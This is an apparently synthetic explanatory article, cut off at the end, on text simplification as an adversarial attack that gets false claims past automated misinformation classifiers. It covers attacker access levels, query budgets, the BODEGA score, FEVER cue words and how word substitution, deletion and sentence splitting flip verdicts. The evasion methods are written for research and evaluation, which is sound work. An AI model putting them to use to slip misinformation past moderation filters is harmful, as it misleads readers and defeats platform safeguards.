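# Text simplification as an attack on misinformation classifiers

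## The attack and how its success is counted

Misinformation classifiers are models trained to label a text as credible or not credible. Large platforms use them to filter posts before a human moderator looks, and sometimes instead of one. Text simplification rewrites a text in easier words and shorter sentences while trying to keep the meaning, mostly for people who find ordinary prose hard to read. Simplifying a false text can change the classifier's label even though a human reader would still find the same falsehood in it, and doing this on purpose is an attack on the classifier.

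In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels the false claim "Physicians have concealed for decades that inhaling onion vapour eradicates influenza within hours" not credible. A simplifier rewrites it as "Doctors have hidden this for decades. Breathing in onion steam gets rid of the flu within hours", and the same classifier labels the new version credible, although it makes the same false claim. The rewrite uses lexical substitution, which replaces a word or phrase with another of similar meaning ("doctors" for "physicians"), and sentence splitting, which turns a long sentence into two short ones. Automatic simplifiers such as MUSS produce such rewrites without any effort from the attacker.

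A classifier's verdict is the label it gives. The target classifier, or "victim" in many papers, is the one whose verdict the attacker wants to change.

### Two kinds of target

Text simplification changes the wording of a text, which is the only evidence some misinformation classifiers use. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) introduces BODEGA, a benchmark that includes several such classifiers. In its news task, the classifier receives a whole article and no outside evidence. It was trained on 60,235 articles, about half of them from outlets that journalists had rated as hyperpartisan, so it learned to judge credibility from how such outlets write and, presumably, from what they write about. In the propaganda task, the input is a single sentence, and the correct label depends on whether annotators marked one of 14 manipulative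 techniques in it, such as flag-waving. In the rumour task, the input is a Twitter thread, including replies.

Other classifiers compare a claim with evidence. Their standard dataset is *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 185,445 short claims labelled against Wikipedia. Annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered many of them, for instance by negating them or swapping one person for another. In a separate step, annotators looked for evidence. A claim is "supported" if the selected sentences alone give strong reason to believe it, "refuted" if they give stronger reason to believe it false, and "not enough info" if nothing in Wikipedia settles the matter. One supported claim, that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, needs two passages as evidence, one placing the riots in Los Angeles County and one giving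 that county's rank by population.

The labels depend on exact wording. Thorne and colleagues advised annotators not to treat "Shakira is Canadian" as refuted by a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships.

A complete fact-checking system retrieves documents, selects sentences from them, and compares those sentences with the claim. BODEGA tests only the comparison. It gives the classifier the claim and the right evidence, drops the "not enough info" cases, and treats supported claims as credible and refuted claims as not credible. "Credible" therefore means that the claim agrees with a particular passage of Wikipedia, which is narrower than what it means for news articles.

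This strictness matters because simplification tends to drop small words. One refuted claim in BODEGA is that David Bowie only sold records in Jamaica, and the evidence gives his worldwide sales. Without "only", the evidence no longer refutes the claim, so a classifier that changed its verdict would be correct.

### What makes a rewrite an adversarial example

An adversarial example is a changed input that gets a different verdict although its correct label has not changed. Write *f* for the classifier, *x* for the original text and *x′* for the rewrite. Then two conditions must hold:

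- *f(x′)* ≠ *f(x)*: the verdict changes.
- The correct label of *x′* is the correct label of *x*.

Anschütz, Mosca and Groh (2024), in *Simpler becomes Harder*, add that the change should be small and that humans should find the result valid and natural. A good simplification is natural more or less by design, but it is often not a small change, which causes a problem discussed later.

A computer can check the first condition by running the classifier twice. The second is much of the difficulty, because someone has to know the correct label of the new text. In one BODEGA case, the original claim was that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is an American film from 1986, and the evidence supported it. The attacking program changed the year in the claim to 1987, and the verdict changed. Only one character differs, but the evidence now contradicts the claim, so the new verdict is correct and the attack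 did not fool the classifier.

A rewrite can also keep the meaning of a passage but change its correct label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label.

In propaganda detection, simplifying a sentence may change its correct label. One sentence in the BODEGA data begins "Despite the hysteria of the left" and is labelled propaganda. A simplifier could reasonably replace "hysteria" with "anger". The factual content would barely change, but an annotator might no longer find a manipulative technique in the sentence, and "no propaganda" would then be the right answer. In the news task, labels belong to the outlet rather than the text, so no rewrite can change them, however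 much of the article it destroys. The second condition, that the true label stays the same, is therefore always met on paper and is not very informative for this task.

Whether a simplified text keeps its meaning and whether it keeps its correct label are separate questions. If the text is a claim paired with evidence, keeping the meaning usually keeps the label too, but for classifiers that work from wording, an experimenter has to argue that the label is still correct.

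### How much access the attacker has

Suppose the attacker has a simplifier and a false text. What happens next depends on what the target classifier gives back.

An attacker with no access to the target classifier simplifies the text once and posts it without testing it first. This is a zero-query rewrite, where a query is one submission of a text to the target classifier to see its response. Anschütz and colleagues call it a blind or zero-iteration attack. An attacker who has the training data can instead train a substitute classifier, attack it as often as needed, and rely on the result working against the real target too. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists this as a transfer-based attack.

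If each query returns a score, the attacker can measure the effect of each replacement. It can keep one that lowers the classifier's certainty from 95% to 70%, for example, and build on it. BERT-ATTACK, a program that replaces words with candidates from the language model BERT, used such scores to attack the sentence about "the hysteria of the left". The target, a small neural network of the BiLSTM type, had classified the sentence as containing propaganda with 94.76% certainty. BERT-ATTACK tried 26 versions and ended with one that has "Given" in place of "Despite", which the network classified as containing no propaganda with 54.65% certainty.

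If each query returns only the label, that same replacement looks like a failure, because the label is still "propaganda". The attacker has to cross the threshold by trial and error, without knowing how near it is. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argues that this situation deserves study because real applications rarely reveal scores.

White-box access, the most an attacker can have, lets them inspect the model itself and compute which words matter most, but nobody expects a platform to allow it.

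BODEGA gives attackers the classifier's scores, a general description of the classifier, its training data and unlimited queries. Przybyła and colleagues concede that this is generous, since platforms reveal almost nothing about their automatic moderation. BERT-ATTACK needed an average of 910 queries per news article, and a genetic algorithm that repeatedly replaces words needed about 1,740. A real user who submitted hundreds of versions of one article would probably lose their account before finding a version that worked. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) therefore allows only 50 queries in most of its tests, citing estimates that social media platforms accept between 10 and 100 posts a day from one user.

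Success rates are not comparable when the attackers had different levels of access to the classifier. If one rewrite, made without seeing the classifier's output, changes half of all verdicts, that is more worrying than a 90% success rate after 900 queries that return scores, because anyone can do it and a limit on queries does not stop it.

### Three ways of counting

The loosest count takes any change of verdict as a success. Anschütz and colleagues count this way, comparing the verdict on the original text with the verdict on the simplified version without checking whether either is correct. Their prediction change rate is the share of texts whose verdict changes. It suits their question of whether classifiers are consistent, but it is not quite a measure of attack, though their abstract uses it as an attack success rate. BODEGA calls the same count "untargeted".

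A stricter count includes only texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the rewrite and incorrectly after it. Morris and colleagues build this into their definition by starting from correctly predicted inputs. BODEGA's "targeted" setting is narrower still, including only non-credible texts that the classifier initially labelled as non-credible. These are the texts that matter to someone spreading misinformation. The opposite error, in which simplification changes a true text's label from credible to non-credible, is useless to that person but would harm someone who writes plainly for readers who need it.

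Both counts assume that the original label still applies to the rewrite. The strictest count has human readers confirm this. This check can matter a lot. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed altered reviews to 378 people. The readers' labels disagreed with the official ones for 28% of the altered texts, compared with 11% of the unaltered ones.

The counts can differ widely, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a classifier is given 100 false texts. It correctly labels 80 of them not credible and misses the other 20. An attacker then simplifies each text once, without querying the classifier, and 30 labels change. Of these, 20 go from not credible to credible, and 10 go from credible to not credible, correcting the classifier's errors. Readers compare the 20 newly missed texts with their originals and find that 12 still say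 the same thing.

| What counts as success | Texts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any change of verdict | 30 | 30% of all 100 texts |
| Right verdict becomes wrong | 20 | 25% of the 80 first labelled correctly |
| Right becomes wrong, and readers confirm the meaning | 12 | 15% of those 80 |

The same experiment can therefore be correctly reported as having a success rate of 30% or 15%. The rate also depends on the denominator. Dividing the 12 confirmed cases by all 100 texts, rather than by the 80 that the classifier originally got right, gives 12%. Accuracy on the original labels falls by only 10 points, from 80% to 70%, because the simplification accidentally corrects 10 earlier errors, offsetting half of the 20 new ones.

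In the eight texts that readers rejected, the simplifier may have changed the claim, perhaps by turning "cures influenza" into "helps with influenza" or by dropping a name. Some of the new texts may be true, which makes the classifier's new verdict correct. Others may state a different falsehood, so the classifier is wrong but the text no longer carries the attacker's message. A count of changed verdicts alone does not separate these eight texts from the 12 successful attacks.

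### The BODEGA score

Asking people is slow and costs money, so most studies in this area use a formula in place of readers. The usual method sets a minimum similarity between original and rewrite and then measures how far accuracy falls. Przybyła and colleagues object that there is no easy way to choose that minimum, and ask how many words one can replace in a real news piece before it stops being credible. They grade the similarity instead. For a single text:

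BODEGA score = verdict change × semantic similarity × character similarity

Verdict change is 1 if the target classifier's verdict differs and 0 if it does not. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a trained model for comparing sentences that researchers use to grade machine translation. It runs from 0 to 1, and for longer texts BODEGA matches up the sentences of the two versions and averages over the pairs. Character similarity rests on the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other:

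character similarity = 1 − (Levenshtein distance ÷ length of the longer text)

In one successful attack, the program replaced "homes" with "houses" in a sentence of about 200 characters. That takes two edits, so the character similarity is about 0.99.

An attack's overall score is the average of its scores on all attacked texts, with a zero for each text whose verdict did not change. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used the same formula to rank six teams in InCrediblAE, a competition in attacking misinformation classifiers, though human ratings produced a very different order.

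In a made-up example, two rewrites of the same text both change the classifier's verdict and score 0.70 on BLEURT. One replaces a single word and has 95% character similarity to the original. The other is a proper simplification that changes words throughout and splits a long sentence in two, and it has 50% similarity.

- Word swap: 1 × 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.67
- Simplification: 1 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35

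The two are equally faithful by the formula's own measure of meaning, but the simplification gets about half the score. Averaging also hides how often an attack succeeds. A word-swapping attack that works on half the texts, scoring 0.67 on each, averages 0.33, while a simplifier that works on every text, scoring 0.35 on each, averages 0.35. These averages are nearly equal, even though the simplifier gets twice as many texts past the classifier.

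The character term measures how similar the strings are, and is meant to reward changes that a reader would hardly notice, such as replacing letters with lookalikes ("ca||" for "call"). Simplification doesn't rely on such changes, and its readers never see the original, so the number of letters changed makes no difference to them.

SCPN, one of BODEGA's eight attack methods, is close to simplification in that it paraphrases whole texts, without any guidance from the score. On news articles it changed 82% of the verdicts with about 12 queries each, but its BODEGA score was 0.00. BERT-ATTACK changed 90% with 910 queries each and scored 0.56. The character term only partly explains SCPN's low score. Its semantic similarity on those articles was 0.09, which suggests that little of the content survived, and without the character term it would still score only about 0.07. On single sentences in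 the propaganda task, the paraphrases were better, with a semantic similarity of 0.38, and the character term cuts the score roughly in half, from about 0.2 to 0.11.

The formula can also give high scores to attacks that change the meaning. The attack that changed a film's year from 1986 to 1987 was among the 20 highest-scoring in its task. Przybyła and colleagues manually checked 80 top-scoring attacks, 20 per task, and judged that 82.5% had kept the original meaning. For claims with evidence, 5 of the 20 had not.

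A low BODEGA score for simplification may mean that the rewrite failed to change the classifier's verdicts, that it lost the meaning, or only that its wording differs from the original. BODEGA also reports a separate score for each of these three parts, and the separate scores are more useful for judging heavy rewriting.

### Where the idea came from

BODEGA came out of ERINIA, a project at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona that ran from November 2022 to October 2024 and studied how well credibility classifiers stand up to hostile users. In *ERINIA*, Przybyła and Saggion (2023) describe the project and imagine a rumour-monger who tries to post the headline "Radioactive dust approaching from the Mediterranean!", is stopped by a filter, and tries "Radioactive dust coming from the south!" instead. They don't call this simplification, but it looks much like it, because the second headline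 has a plainer verb and a vaguer place.

In the same paper, Przybyła and Saggion point out that too many changes destroy the meaning of the text, which defeats the purpose of the attack. They note that other fields already work on rewriting under constraints, and they hope "to draw the inspiration" for better adversarial examples from text simplification and style transfer (putting a text into a different style). The paper reports no experiment on this, and nobody appears to have published a test of MUSS itself against a misinformation classifier since. Przybyła and colleagues followed up on this idea in the 2024 work with the 50-query limit, where they made "simplify" one of six rewriting instructions for a language model and then cut the model's output into small changes that a search could try one at a time.

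## How a simplifier rewrites text, and why a verdict can change

MUSS is designed to make sentences easier to read, including in languages with few examples of simplified text to train on, and it has no setting for deceiving a classifier. Whether its output changes a verdict depends on which words it replaces or drops and what the classifier learned about those words in training.

### How MUSS learns to simplify

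Earlier simplifiers mostly learned from matched pairs, each with a sentence from English Wikipedia and its counterpart in Simple English Wikipedia. The usual collection, WikiLarge, has 296,402 pairs, and most languages have nothing like it. *MUSS* (2020), by Louis Martin, Angela Fan and colleagues, describes a system that can learn from paraphrases instead. These are pairs of passages that say the same thing in different words, and neither has to be simpler than the other. The web is full of them, and MUSS finds them in four steps:

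1. Cut web pages into passages of one or more adjacent sentences, up to 300 characters long. For English this gave a billion passages.
2. Convert each passage into a list of numbers with LASER, a model that gives passages of similar meaning similar numbers.
3. Look up the eight nearest neighbours of each passage, and keep those that are very close and also stand out from the other neighbours.
4. Discard pairs that are nearly identical, that come from overlapping parts of one document, or in which one passage contains the other.

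About 1.19 million English pairs remain. A passage can hold several sentences, so some pairs match one long sentence with two short ones, and the model can learn from these to split sentences.

Passages are paired because their numbers are close, which is an imperfect substitute for having the same meaning, and nobody checks that the meanings match. One published pair matches tips for managing "stress" with tips for managing "anxiety". Another matches a sentence about cancer cells breaking apart with one about brain cells dying, which gives the simplifier an example to follow in which the subject of a medical claim changes.

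The developers then fine-tuned BART, a language model that had already learned to reconstruct damaged text, on these pairs. Models of this type read a source text and write a new one piece by piece. For a source *x*, a target text *y* and control values *c*, the standard training objective is to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = − Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *y₁* … *yₜ₋₁*, *x*, *c*)

The model should give a high probability to each piece *yₜ* of the target, given the source, the controls and the pieces before it.

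The control values are what turn a paraphraser into a simplifier. They come from ACCESS, an earlier system that Martin, Villemonte de la Clergerie and colleagues (2019), in *Controllable Sentence Simplification*, trained on WikiLarge. MUSS uses four of them, with one small adjustment:

| Control | What it compares in the two texts | What a low value requests |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of characters | A shorter text, usually with less detail |
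| Amount of change | Character similarity, counting only replacements | More rewording |
| Word frequency | How rare the words are | Commoner words |
| Syntactic depth | How many layers of grammatical dependence the sentence has | Flatter sentences, often split in two |

During training, a program computes these values from each pair and puts them in front of the source text. One example from Martin and colleagues pairs "He settled in London, devoting himself chiefly to practical teaching" with "He teaches in London". The first has 71 characters and the second has 22, so the length value is 0.3. From many such pairs, the model learns what a rewrite at 0.3 looks like. When someone uses the trained model, there is no target text to measure, so the user supplies the values. Setting the length to 0.8 tells the model to write a text about 80% as long as the original.

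MUSS's developers chose the four control values by automatic search, and the same values apply to every sentence. They tried 64 settings and kept the one with the best SARI, a score from 0 to 100 that compares the words a system added, kept and deleted with the choices of human simplifiers. The search made little difference. On ASSET, a test set of 359 Wikipedia sentences with ten human simplifications each, the tuned values scored 42.65, while setting all four controls to 0.8 by rule of thumb scored 42.49.

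Neither the loss nor SARI checks for truth or uses a classifier's verdict. A false sentence paired with an equally false paraphrase is as good a training example as a true pair. Training therefore doesn't push MUSS to correct false claims or to find wording that gets past a filter, and any change in a verdict is a side effect. An attacker who can query the classifier several times could search for such wording by running the same text through MUSS at different settings and submitting each result.

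### What the rewrites look like

The *MUSS* paper includes a few outputs from the version trained only on web paraphrases. "Landsberg prison, which is in the town's western outskirts, was completed in 1910" becomes "The Landsberg prison, which is near the town, was built in 1910". Most readers would accept that, though being in a town's outskirts is not quite the same as being near the town. In a sentence about hornets, "aerial nests" becomes "nests in the air", and the word "primarily" disappears. Debussy's *Nocturnes*, described in the original as an orchestral composition in three movements, becomes "a piece of music for orchestra".

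These losses are small. Five volunteers rated how well 50 of the model's English outputs preserved meaning, and gave them an average of 3.20 out of 4, compared with 3.44 for simplifications written by people. But the developers also report worse errors, especially names that the model drops or invents.

Strong control settings can also make a model drop or add information. ACCESS is cruder than MUSS and isn't built on BART, but its published outputs show the effect of each control separately. One test sentence introduces Iron Maiden's first album and mentions its release date. With the length control at 0.75, ACCESS drops the date. With the syntactic depth control at 0.75, it moves the date to a separate sentence and describes the band as "British", which is true but was not in the source. With the word-frequency control at 0.5, it describes Iron Maiden as "a city of the state of Arkansas".

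MUSS also works on short passages, so users have to simplify a news article a sentence or two at a time. If the article names a woman and calls her "she" three paragraphs later, the model has no access to the name when it rewrites the later sentence.

### Language models as simplifiers

Most people who want a simpler text today would ask a general language model. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Simplicity*, compared the two approaches. They asked three language models to make sentences easier for non-native speakers by replacing difficult words, deleting unimportant information and splitting long sentences, and gave three examples with each request. They used two test sets, ASSET and a set of 300 medical texts.

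| System | SARI, Wikipedia | School grade, Wikipedia | SARI, medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSS, web paraphrases only | 42.29 | 8.18 | 35.15 |
| MUSS, with WikiLarge added | 44.90 | 5.29 | 35.12 |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | 46.20 | 6.53 | 38.91 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 47.27 | 5.62 | 39.55 |
| GPT-4o | 49.20 | 7.20 | 40.81 |

All three language models scored higher than MUSS on SARI. On the Wikipedia sentences they also scored higher than the human simplifications, which got 45.27 when compared with one another. The order is different in the school-grade column, which is estimated from sentence length and syllables per word. By this measure, the version of MUSS trained with WikiLarge wrote the plainest text, about two grades below GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's rewrites are closer to what people would write, but they don't necessarily affect a classifier more.

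The language models in this comparison date from 2024, and newer ones are probably better simplifiers. In *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings* (2025), three specialists rated 80 simplifications from four models, and the ratings rose with model size (rank correlation 0.759). The sample was small, with only 20 source sentences.

*Simplify-This* (Cohen, Bul and colleagues, 2026) tested nine very small models, each with under a billion parameters, first with a range of prompts and then after fine-tuning on about 124,000 sentence pairs from a cleaned WikiLarge. The prompted models often returned the sentence unchanged. For many of the prompts that scored best on a standard quality measure, more than half the outputs were identical to the inputs. An unchanged text cannot change a classifier's verdict, so anyone who wants to run a model of this size on a laptop would still have to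 fine-tune it, much as MUSS's developers did.

Prompted models also choose words differently. Wu and Arase (2024), in *An In-depth Evaluation of GPT-4 in Sentence Simplification with Error-based Human Assessment*, found that GPT-4 made fewer errors than a fine-tuned simplifier with MUSS-style controls but struggled with replacing words. In a preliminary look at ChatGPT-3.5, they noticed that it often replaced expressions with harder ones. A requested simplification may therefore contain rarer words than the original. Researchers are still studying how to steer models precisely. *SimpCue* (2026) gives the model notes, based on expert annotation, on what makes each sentence difficult.

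Some newer systems check whether the rewrite keeps the source's meaning, which MUSS does not do. The simplifier in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) uses one Gemini model to rewrite the text and another to look for lost or distorted content, and the results guide repeated changes to the prompt. This check compares the rewrite with its source, not with the facts, so a careful simplifier given a false article returns the same falsehood in plainer words, which is what the attack needs. Such a check has many errors to catch, since annotators in *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025) marked errors in 69.16% of the simplifications they examined, though some of those errors affected only fluency.

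### Cue words

Replacing a word can change a verdict if the classifier gave some weight to the old one. The best-documented case is FEVER, a set of claims labelled against Wikipedia. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT to label FEVER claims without showing it any evidence. BERT scored 61.7% on a task that should be close to impossible without evidence. Always giving the same one of the three labels scores 33.3%, and a leading system that did see the evidence scored only about eight points higher than BERT.

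Much of the explanation lies in how people wrote the claims. Annotators often made a claim false by adding a negation, so certain phrases came to signal a label. To find these phrases, Schuster and colleagues scored each phrase *w* against each label *l*:

LMI(*w*, *l*) = *p*(*w*, *l*) × log( *p*(*l* | *w*) ÷ *p*(*l*) )

The first factor favours phrases that turn up often with the label. The second favours phrases that make the label more likely than usual. Several of the top phrases for refuted claims appear below, with the share of their occurrences that fall in refuted claims:

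| Phrase | Training claims | Development claims |
|---|---|---|
| did not | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| yet to | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| refused to | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| failed to | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| only ever | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| unable to | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Another possible explanation is that BERT had already learned many of the facts from Wikipedia, which was part of its training data. Schuster and colleagues tested this by training an older type of classifier twice, once with word representations that carry some knowledge of the world and once with random ones. It scored 57.3% with the first and 54.1% with the second, so this knowledge helps a little, but most of the classifier's advantage over guessing remains without it.

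Giving the classifier evidence doesn't stop it from using these cues. The same researchers wrote new claims and evidence so that each phrase appears equally often with both labels. For example, real evidence refutes the claim "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers", but they also paired it with an invented passage in which he played only for the Giants, which makes the correct label "supported". A BERT classifier that read both claim and evidence scored 86.2% on ordinary FEVER pairs but 58.3% on the new ones, where random guessing would get 50%. Some of that drop may occur because many of the new passages contradict well-known facts, so a model that relies on facts from its training data will get those pairs wrong. But a classifier that mainly compared claim with evidence would probably not do so badly.

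*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports similar figures for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. With the "not enough info" claims removed, as they are in BODEGA, RoBERTa labelled 79.09% of FEVER claims correctly from the claim alone and 92.24% with evidence. On MultiFC and Liar-Plus, two other fact-checking datasets, it did better with the claim alone than with the accompanying text, though that text is not really evidence in either dataset.

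FEVER probably exaggerates the problem, because its claims are artificial. Its phrases most strongly linked to refuted claims include "is only", "incapable of" and "is not". *FaVIQ* (2021) builds claims from questions that people actually asked, and finds much weaker links between phrases and labels.

How much a simplifier disturbs such cues depends on their wording. Many of FEVER's are already plain English. "Did not" does not need simplifying, and changing "failed to" to "did not" only replaces one sign of a refuted claim with another. Some cues survive even translation. In *CsFEVER and CTKFacts* (2022), the Czech words for "is not" and "only" were still among the top 20 cues after the claims were translated from English. Simplification should do more damage where the cues are rare or emotionally charged words, as they may well be in hyperpartisan news, because simplifiers are designed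 to replace such words.

### A toy classifier

A very simple classifier shows how two ordinary substitutions can be enough. Suppose it gives every word a weight, adds the weights to a constant, and converts the total score *s* into a probability that the text is not credible:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The classifier labels a text "not credible" if *p* is at least 0.5, which happens when *s* is at least zero. For example, a simplifier might rewrite the false sentence "Officials concealed the catastrophic leak" as "Officials hid the terrible leak". The weights are invented, and words not listed have a weight of zero.

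| | Original | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| concealed / hid | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| catastrophic / terrible | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Score | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Probability of "not credible" | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Verdict | Not credible | Credible |

Together, the two milder synonyms lower the score by 0.7, which changes the verdict. Neither changes it alone. With "terrible" but not "hid", the score is 0.1 and the probability is 0.52, so the verdict does not change.

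A drop of 0.7 always halves the odds, but it changes the verdict only if the score starts near the threshold. If the sentence had started with a score of 3, the same two substitutions would have lowered the probability from 0.95 to 0.91. A highly accurate classifier can still have many texts near its threshold, and a rewrite could change their verdicts even if nobody designed it with the classifier in mind.

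The classifier could equally have learned the opposite weights. If "hid" were common in conspiracy stories and "concealed" in court reports, simplifying would have made the sentence look less credible. MUSS has no information about the classifier's weights, so it helps an attacker only if plain words happen to be associated with credible texts in the classifier's training data, or if the attacker tries several rewrites and picks one that works.

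In real classifiers such as BERT, a word's effect depends on the words around it rather than on one fixed weight. Synonyms also get similar internal representations, which should soften the effect of replacing one with another, but doesn't always. When "Given" replaced "Despite" in the BODEGA propaganda sentence, the network's certainty fell by the equivalent of about 3.1 on the toy classifier's scale, more than four times the drop in the table. BERT-ATTACK found this replacement by searching for it, so it isn't a typical example.

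### What splitting a sentence changes

Splitting can leave nearly every word in place and still alter what a classifier has to work with. The following example is reasoning about what could happen, not an experimental result. Take this invented claim and a passage of evidence that refutes it:

- Claim: "Although the agency approved the drug in 2015, it did not test the drug on children."
- Evidence: "The agency approved the drug in 2015 after it tested the drug on 400 children."

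A simplifier might produce "The agency approved the drug in 2015. It did not test it on children." The evidence still refutes the simplified claim, so the correct verdict is the same.

The simplified version drops the word "although", which marked the missing test as surprising given the approval. A reader can easily supply that contrast, but a classifier may have used "although" as a cue, like "Despite" in the propaganda sentence. In one of the tests by Qiang and colleagues, the simplifier is instructed to write simple sentences with no clauses or conjunctions at all, so it has to remove such words.

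Other linking words express part of the claim. "The agency approved the drug because its director owned shares in the maker" is an accusation. A simplifier can split it into "The agency approved the drug. Its director owned shares in the maker." Both of these statements may be true, and the reader is left to infer the accusation. If a classifier now labels the text credible, it may be right about what the text literally states.

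Simplification can also make pronouns harder to interpret. "It did not test it on children" contains "it" twice, once for the agency and once for the drug. People can easily tell which is which, and a classifier that reads both sentences together may too. A system that checks one sentence at a time would have no name to look up. Simplifiers do produce such pronouns. When Martin and colleagues set ACCESS to reduce syntactic depth, it split a sentence about nature trails and began the second half with "They". At the most extreme setting, it called Debussy's *Nocturnes* "a French orchestra" and began a second sentence with "It was started by Claude Debussy in three movements".

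The negation is still there, but only in the second sentence. The first sentence is now a true statement that the evidence fully supports.

Finally, the split increases the claim's word overlap with the evidence. The original claim has 13 different words, and 9 of them (69%) also occur in the evidence, counting "test" and "tested" as different words. The split removes "although", which is not in the evidence, so the overlap rises to 9 of 12 (75%). All the words in the first new sentence occur in the evidence, as do half of those in the second. A classifier that treats shared words as a sign of agreement would move towards the wrong verdict, "supported".

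Some classifiers do rely on overlap in this way. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) describes models trained to recognise duplicate questions that did worse than chance on pairs with scrambled word order, apparently in part because they relied on shared words. However, those models detect paraphrases, not misinformation, and a rise from 69% to 75% is small. Splitting may also matter less than changing words. Anschütz and colleagues tested Italian topic, sentiment and emotion classifiers and found that word-level edits changed at least as many predictions as phrase-level edits such as splitting.

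### Missing details, vaguer names and a plainer register

Simplifiers also delete words. The MUSS outputs above lost "primarily" and "in three movements", and Qiang and colleagues instructed language models to delete unimportant information without defining what counts as unimportant. Modifiers such as "all", "never", "in 2015" and "without a prescription" are easy to drop because a sentence stays grammatical without them, but they are often the part of a claim that is false.

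Simplification can make names vaguer. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks on systems that check claims against evidence. One attack replaces specific names with general terms, such as "Harvard University" with "university". This mainly harms the search for evidence, since a system cannot retrieve the page on Harvard for a claim that no longer mentions it. A name can also be a cue for a classifier that works from wording alone, and hiding the names made a fake-news classifier more consistent in one of Anschütz and colleagues' tests.

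The third route is register, or how formal the text sounds. Another attack in the survey rewrote FEVER claims as casual remarks, using a version of BART, the model underneath MUSS, that had been fine-tuned on conversations. This reduced one retrieval tool's success at finding the right documents from 90% to 72.2%. Simplified prose is a different register from casual speech, but both differ from the encyclopedic sentences on which such systems train.

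### When the classifier is right to change its verdict

Deleting a modifier or a name can change what a text claims. An experiment that simplifies texts automatically and scores the classifier against the original labels may then count a correct verdict on the simplified text as an error.

Van, Tang and Surdeanu (2021) hoped that simplification would help classifiers, but ran into this problem in *How May I Help You?*. They used ACCESS to simplify MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Checking a claim against evidence requires the same kind of comparison, though MNLI is not a misinformation dataset. A BERT classifier's accuracy fell from 82.78% on the original test pairs to 71.10% on the simplified ones.

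One of the paper's example pairs shows where some of the loss comes from. The first sentence reports that Spain's tourist industry continued to expand, and the second is "Tourism is not very big in Spain", so the correct label is "contradiction". ACCESS dropped the "not", and BERT then predicted that "Tourism is very big in Spain" follows from the first sentence. That prediction is sensible for the simplified sentence, but the experiment counts it as a mistake because it still uses the original label.

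When Van and colleagues used an older simplifier called NTS, accuracy fell to 33.25%, about the same as guessing among three labels. This is strange because NTS had kept more of the original wording than ACCESS. They suggest that the simplifications were poor, but a fault in the output could also have caused the drop, and the result is weak evidence of how classifiers respond to simpler language.

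Their other experiment gives a rough idea of how much lost content can matter. The task was to identify the relation between two named things in a sentence, such as a person and a job title. ACCESS kept both names in only 66% of the training sentences. On F1, a measure that combines missed and false detections, a classifier called SpanBERT scored 66.70 on the original test sentences and 62.42 on the simplified ones. When Van and colleagues used the original sentence wherever simplification had lost a name, the score rose to 64.12, recovering 1.7 of the 4.3 points lost. With a different classifier, the same substitution recovered half of the loss.

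These figures suggest that much of a drop in accuracy after automatic simplification can come from sentences where the simplifier destroyed information the task needs. They don't separate the two causes cleanly, because going back to the original also undoes every harmless change of wording in the same sentence, and a sentence that keeps both names may have lost something else.

A single word can be both a cue and part of a claim's content. In the claim about David Bowie's record sales in Jamaica, "only" affects the meaning, and in FEVER it is also one of the strongest signs of a refuted claim. If a simplifier deletes "only" and the verdict changes from refuted to supported, the classifier may have compared the new claim with Bowie's worldwide sales, or the verdict may have changed just because the cue was gone. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by replacing the evidence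 with a passage saying that Bowie sold no records in Jamaica. That passage refutes the claim with or without "only", so a classifier that still changed its verdict when the word was deleted would be responding to the wording.

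## Tests that simplify once, without querying the classifier

To measure how often a zero-query simplification gets a false text past a misinformation classifier, an experimenter would simplify texts known to be false, run the classifier on the original and simplified versions, and have readers check that the false claim survived. Nobody appears to have published such a test with MUSS, either on a classifier that relies on wording or on one that checks claims against evidence.

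Four studies come close to testing misinformation classifiers on automatically simplified text. Anschütz and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers, including one that detects fake news, on sentences that people had simplified. *(Dis)improved?!* (Anschütz, Damaratskaya and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same Munich group, used the automatic simplifier MUSS, but tested topic and sentiment classifiers. Van and colleagues ran automatic simplifiers on labelled texts, but for tasks other than misinformation detection. Mehdiyev's *Vulnerability of Fake News Detectors under Flagship LLM Laundering* tested misinformation classifiers on false articles that language models had rewritten but not simplified.

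| Study | Who or what rewrote the texts | Misinformation classifiers tested | Correct labels known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anschütz and colleagues, 2024 | People | One, plus GPT-3.5 | No |
| Van and colleagues | ACCESS and NTS | None | Yes |
| Anschütz and colleagues, 2025 | MUSS and eight other simplifiers | None | Yes |
| Mehdiyev | Three language models | Four | Yes |

### Sentences that people had already simplified

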